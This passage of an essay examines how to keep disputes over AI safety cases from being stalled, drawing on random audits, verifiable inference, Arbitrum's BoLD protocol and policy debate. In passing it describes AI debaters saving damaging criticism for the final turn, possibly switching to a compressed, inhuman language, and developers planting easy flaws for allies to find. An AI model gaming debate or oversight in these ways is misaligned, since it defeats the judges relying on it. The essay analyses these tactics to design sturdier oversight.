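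In this example, separate clocks make matters worse if both sides get equal time. If each side gets 45 days and its clock runs only during its turn, the challenger can exhaust the developer's time with 46 objections, which take less than six days to write. A better division would be 80 days for the developer and ten for the challenger. The challenger could then raise 80 objections, and the developer would have time to answer them all. Judges who set time limits for trials have a similar difficulty in deciding whose time to count. Clocks do prevent a party from stalling by moving slowly, but they are hard on a challenger who works alone in her spare time.

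Banning repeated objections may not end the dispute soon enough. If a safety case has 100 steps and a challenger can ask three different questions about each, she can raise 300 objections without repeating herself, and 90 would be enough to make the dispute run too long. The ban can also harm a challenger who states a sound objection badly the first time and finds the evidence for it later.

The reviewer could instead do without challengers and inspect ten of the 100 steps at random. If each inspection takes a day, the review always takes ten days, and nobody can prolong it. But the reviewer catches a single flaw only 10 percent of the time. With five flaws, the chance of catching at least one is

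1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96) ≈ 0.42.

A large enough penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. If a false claim with one flaw is worth $10 million to the developer, and the reviewer checks one of its ten steps at random, a fine of more than $90 million makes the claim unprofitable on average, provided the developer can pay. Random checking helps a challenger who suspects a flaw but can't locate it, since she no longer has to. It works worst for a challenger who knows exactly where the flaw is, because nine times out of ten the reviewer will check a different step. Letting her choose one of the ten steps to be checked solves that problem and adds almost no work.

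Random checks also work badly if the errors are concentrated in a few places. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, wanted to let customers check that a server had really run the AI model they asked for. Their first idea was to recalculate one randomly chosen value inside the network. But in their experiments the discrepancies typically appeared only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even when the final answer was wrong. They now pick a random part of the output and check a chain of values from there back to the input. A reviewer of a safety case could similarly start from the main conclusion and follow one line of support down to the evidence.

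### Disputes that a computer can settle

Several of these remedies already protect large sums of money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and running a long calculation on it is expensive. Services such as Arbitrum therefore process transactions elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. A result becomes final after about a week unless somebody posts a conflicting one. Customers can't withdraw money to Ethereum until the result is final, so an attacker who steals nothing can still harm them by prolonging a dispute.

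The basic method for settling these disputes is refereed delegation, which lets a weak computer decide which of two powerful ones did a long calculation correctly. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) explains it with two characters, Daria and Charlie, who agree on how a calculation started but not on how it ended. They narrow the dispute by bisection, the halving procedure from the debate about prime numbers. At each step, Daria commits to a state of the machine at the halfway point, and Charlie picks which half to dispute. A dispute on Arbitrum could plausibly involve 2⁵⁵ instructions (about 36 quadrillion), which 55 halvings reduce to one. A program on Ethereum then checks that instruction and declares a winner.

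Charlie can run the whole calculation himself, so he always knows which half is wrong, and Daria can't hide an error by spreading it through a long argument. Here, having to name the flaw doesn't harm an honest challenger with a good enough computer.

Each side also puts down a deposit, which the loser forfeits, and has a chess clock with about a week on it. The clocks allow this much time because an attacker might be able to keep other people's messages off Ethereum for a while. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), Ethereum's community widely accepts that nobody could do this for more than seven days without provoking a collective response. If every move had its own one-week deadline, 55 halvings could take more than a year. With chess clocks, a two-party dispute lasts about two weeks at most.

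### Losing on purpose

Deposits and clocks did not prevent delays when many attackers worked together. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, describes the weaknesses of two earlier designs. Under the 2018 design, an attacker could post one false result after another, losing a deposit each time, and nothing would ever become final.

The design that Arbitrum introduced in 2020 guaranteed an eventual result, but a cleverer attack could delay it. One attacker backs a false result, and accomplices back the true one. The accomplices arrange to face the first attacker before any honest party can, then lose on purpose, as slowly as their clocks allow. Alvarez and colleagues put the delay at roughly two challenge periods, of about a week each, for every deposit the attackers give up, so ten deposits could delay the result by about twenty weeks. Arbitrum therefore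 let only an approved group take part in disputes, which also excluded honest outsiders who might have spotted an error.

BoLD, which Arbitrum had adopted by April 2025, removes the need for an approved group. Anyone who posts a result must also post a single short cryptographic fingerprint covering every intermediate state of the calculation. Later moves must match the fingerprint, so an accomplice can no longer back the true result and then defend it badly. One honest participant is enough, because any honest participant can take over the defence. BoLD also runs all disputes at once instead of one after another.

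Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute then ends within about

2 × (C + D),

where C is the longest total time for which an attacker can block messages, about a week, and D is the few hours that the necessary moves normally take. The number of false results doesn't appear in the formula.

Each claim in the dispute has a timer that runs while nobody contests it. The proof shows that in every unit of time, at least one of four things happens on each branch of the dispute about the true result: a timer advances, the dispute narrows by a level, a move uses up some of its normal delay, or the attacker uses up some blocking time. The last three can happen only a limited number of times, so the timers must reach the total needed for victory, however much money the attacker spends. The proof covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, as long as its assumptions about blocking and cryptography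 hold.

### What does an honest challenger have to pay?

Running every dispute at once is expensive for the honest side. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, calculates the best deposit for a simplified version. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the deposit and P the cost of defeating one false result. The attacker can post T/B false results, so the honest side needs at most

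(T/B) × P + B.

A small deposit lets the attacker post many false results, and a large one is hard to afford. The total the honest side needs is lowest, at 2√(T × P), when the deposit B is √(T × P), where T is the attacker's budget and P is the cost per false result. If the attacker has 3 million ether (Ethereum's currency) and the cost per false result is 1.3 ether, the best deposit is about 2,000 ether and the honest side needs about 4,000. That is little more than a thousandth of the attacker's budget, but it comes to $8 million at the exchange rate Shoup used, $2,000 per ether.

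The version Arbitrum runs saves computing work by settling disputes in three stages, and it requires further deposits at each stage. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the initial deposit as 3,600 ether, or about $7.2 million at the same rate. It estimates that defending against a $1 billion attack would take about $100 million in deposits, which the honest side would get back. People who can't afford a deposit may pool their money, and anyone can check results for free and raise an alarm. But an alarm has no effect on the dispute unless somebody puts up the money to contest the result, and they have only about 6.4 days to collect it.

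Arbitrum still uses an approved list on a smaller network, Nova, which held about $46 million at the time of the FAQ, compared with about $17 billion on the main network. Very few people would have reason to risk a large deposit to protect so little, and a small deposit would make it cheap to cause delays. A deposit that suits the largest AI developers could create the same problem in a dispute about a small company's model.

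Arbitrum gives a successful challenger only 1 percent of the loser's deposit and sends the rest to a common treasury. Otherwise, an attacker could secretly post both the false result and the true one, lose to itself and collect its own money. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) instead proposes letting winners use their rewards to fund the next round, so that an honest party needs only a fixed amount of money to begin. This is much better for a poor challenger, but it makes the risk of attackers challenging themselves more pressing. In AI oversight, if a regulator rewarded people for finding flaws, a developer might use a similar trick and plant an easy one for a friend to find.

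Tournaments are another way to help a poor challenger. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), claims meet in pairs and the losers drop out, so the honest party has only one opponent at a time. Its costs grow with the logarithm of the number of dishonest opponents, which means that doubling their number adds only about one more round. Unfortunately, each round takes time. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, improve on this by letting a claim lose several rounds before it drops out. An honest party whose messages an attacker has blocked can then survive a few losses, and each round can be much shorter. They compared the methods for an attacker who spends 3 million ether:

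| Protocol | Honest side's deposit | Honest side's other costs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tournament, one stage | 1 ether | 1 ether | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, one stage | 1,000 ether | 3,000 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD, three stages | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |

Nehab and colleagues designed both tournaments, and Shoup defends BoLD, but they largely agree about the trade-off. Shoup's main objection is that small deposits make it inexpensive for an attacker to cause delay. For 3 ether, an attacker could delay Dave by an extra 1.75 days without blocking any messages. If customers were trying to withdraw a million ether that could otherwise earn 5 percent a year, the delay would cost them about 240 ether. In an ordinary week it would cost them only about 1.4 ether, less than the deposit. The right deposit size therefore depends on whether designers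 plan for an ordinary week or a panic.

Shoup also suggests that if an attacker posts about ten false results, the honest side should leave the dispute game and produce a cryptographic proof of the whole calculation. The honest side then never needs more than about 1.8 ether, however many false results the attacker posts. Proving everything all the time would cost up to $14 million a year, so it makes sense to do it only when somebody objects. A developer could likewise offer a short safety case and write out every step only if challengers persist, provided it can complete the longer argument.

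### Where these guarantees stop

All these protocols need a judge that never makes a mistake about the last step. A human judge sometimes would, so if a single defeat were enough to reject a claim, an opponent would again benefit from challenging it repeatedly, as one could in Li and colleagues' repeated debates.

Both sides also have to agree on where the calculation starts and what each instruction does. People who disagree about whether a model is safe may not agree on what counts as a harm, and repeatedly halving their dispute might not lead to a question a machine could answer.

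The method does work for some disputes about AI. Anchuri and colleagues give a version for two servers, at least one of them honest, that disagree about a model's output. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The last step can still be difficult because honest computers may round numbers differently. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that narrows the dispute to a single mathematical operation, then either applies calculated limits on rounding error or asks a committee to repeat the operation. A developer could use such a protocol to prove that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model, but people would still have to judge whether it was the right test.

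### A contest in fast talking

In American policy debate, a competition for school and university students, two teams of two argue about a proposal in a fixed amount of time, and a human judge decides the winner. The affirmative team supports the proposal and has the burden of persuasion. In the high school version, each of the four students gives an eight-minute opening speech, called a constructive, and later a five-minute rebuttal, with three minutes of cross-examination after each constructive. By a common convention, judges treat unanswered arguments as conceded.

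Nobody can stall such a debate by prolonging it, so each side tries to make more arguments than the other has time to answer. Many debaters speak at about 300 words a minute, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post by a former competitor. That is roughly twice the speed of ordinary conversation. The negative team speaks for thirteen minutes, not counting cross-examination, before the first affirmative rebuttal. At 300 words a minute that is 3,900 words, and the affirmative speaker has time for only 1,500 in reply. A weak argument can therefore win because the other team ran out of time to answer it, and a slow, careful speaker is at a disadvantage even when she is right.

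Most of the reward for speed comes from the convention about unanswered arguments. A judge could instead decide what each unanswered argument is worth, but then she would have to work out the missing answers herself, and AI debate is for judges who can't do that. Limiting the length of AI systems' statements instead of their time might not help. The post raises the possibility that models would start arguing in a compressed, inhuman language to fit more in.

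Policy debate has a good answer to one problem from the AI experiments, in which a challenger saved its most damaging criticism for the last turn. Teams may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals, and the affirmative team, which has the burden of proof, speaks last. In the comments on the post, Elasky, who competed in another American format and now studies AI debate, suggests a slightly looser rule. Each side would set out its whole case at the start and could add an argument later only in direct response to something new, so a challenger could still attack a new claim in the proponent's reply.

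Elasky doubts that AI researchers should borrow much else. In his view, the most competitive formats have degenerated into games with hardly any rules beyond the two sides, the speaking times and the announced topic, which the debaters often don't discuss. Another commenter, who won a major international tournament in a different style, says students speak very fast and misuse buzzwords because judges reward it. Training an AI system on a judge's verdicts would put much stronger pressure on the same weaknesses in judging.

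### The rules side by side

Only two of the arrangements below make a challenger give something up for each challenge. BoLD requires deposits, and in recursive debate a debater gives up a little of its score to choose the next claim. Most of the others rely on time limits.

| Regime | Who must persuade? | Who must give specifics? | Default outcome | Interim rule | Who gains by stalling? | Remedy in use |
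|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed card payment (US) | Bank | Customer, in the first notice | Refund | Provisional credit during a long inquiry | Customer, once credited | Deadlines, and no duty to reopen a settled complaint |
| Discrimination suit (US) | Worker | Worker first, then employer | Employer wins | Employer's decision stands | Usually the employer | Limits on discovery and trial time |
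| Recursive debate | Challenger | Challenger | Claim stands | No verdict yet | Dishonest debater | Payment to choose the next claim |
| Prover-estimator debate | Proponent | Proponent, who must say which estimate is wrong | Claim fails | No verdict yet | Neither side | Fixed number of rounds |
| Safety case for a new oil platform (UK) | Operator | Operator | Platform may not start work | Platform stays shut | Objectors | Operator may refuse grossly disproportionate precautions |
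| Weapons-related tests under Anthropic's 2025 policy | Developer | Developer | Stricter safeguards | Release with safeguards | Critics, who can only keep the safeguards in place | Release need not wait for an answer |
| Asbestos ban under the pre-2016 law (US) | EPA | EPA | Product stays legal | Product stays on sale | Industry | None until Congress eased the EPA's burden |
| New medicine (US) | Company | Company | No approval | Product stays off the market | Competitors | Target dates for reviews |
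| Authorisation of a dangerous chemical (EU) | Company | Company | Use must end | Use continues if the company applied in time | Company | Deadline for applying |
| California's SB 53 | State, in court | Developer, in published reports | No penalty | Model stays available | Developer | Deadlines for reports |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developer | Developer | No release | Model stays unreleased | Competitors | Unsettled |
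| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Model stays available | Model stays available | Developer | 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent risk |
| Arbitrum's BoLD | Whoever posts a disputed result | Both sides, down to one instruction | Unchallenged result stands | Withdrawals wait | Attacker who wants delay | Deposits, time limits and simultaneous disputes |
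| Policy debate | Affirmative team | Both teams | Negative team wins | None | Nobody by delay, but fast speakers gain | Fixed speaking times, and no new arguments in rebuttals |
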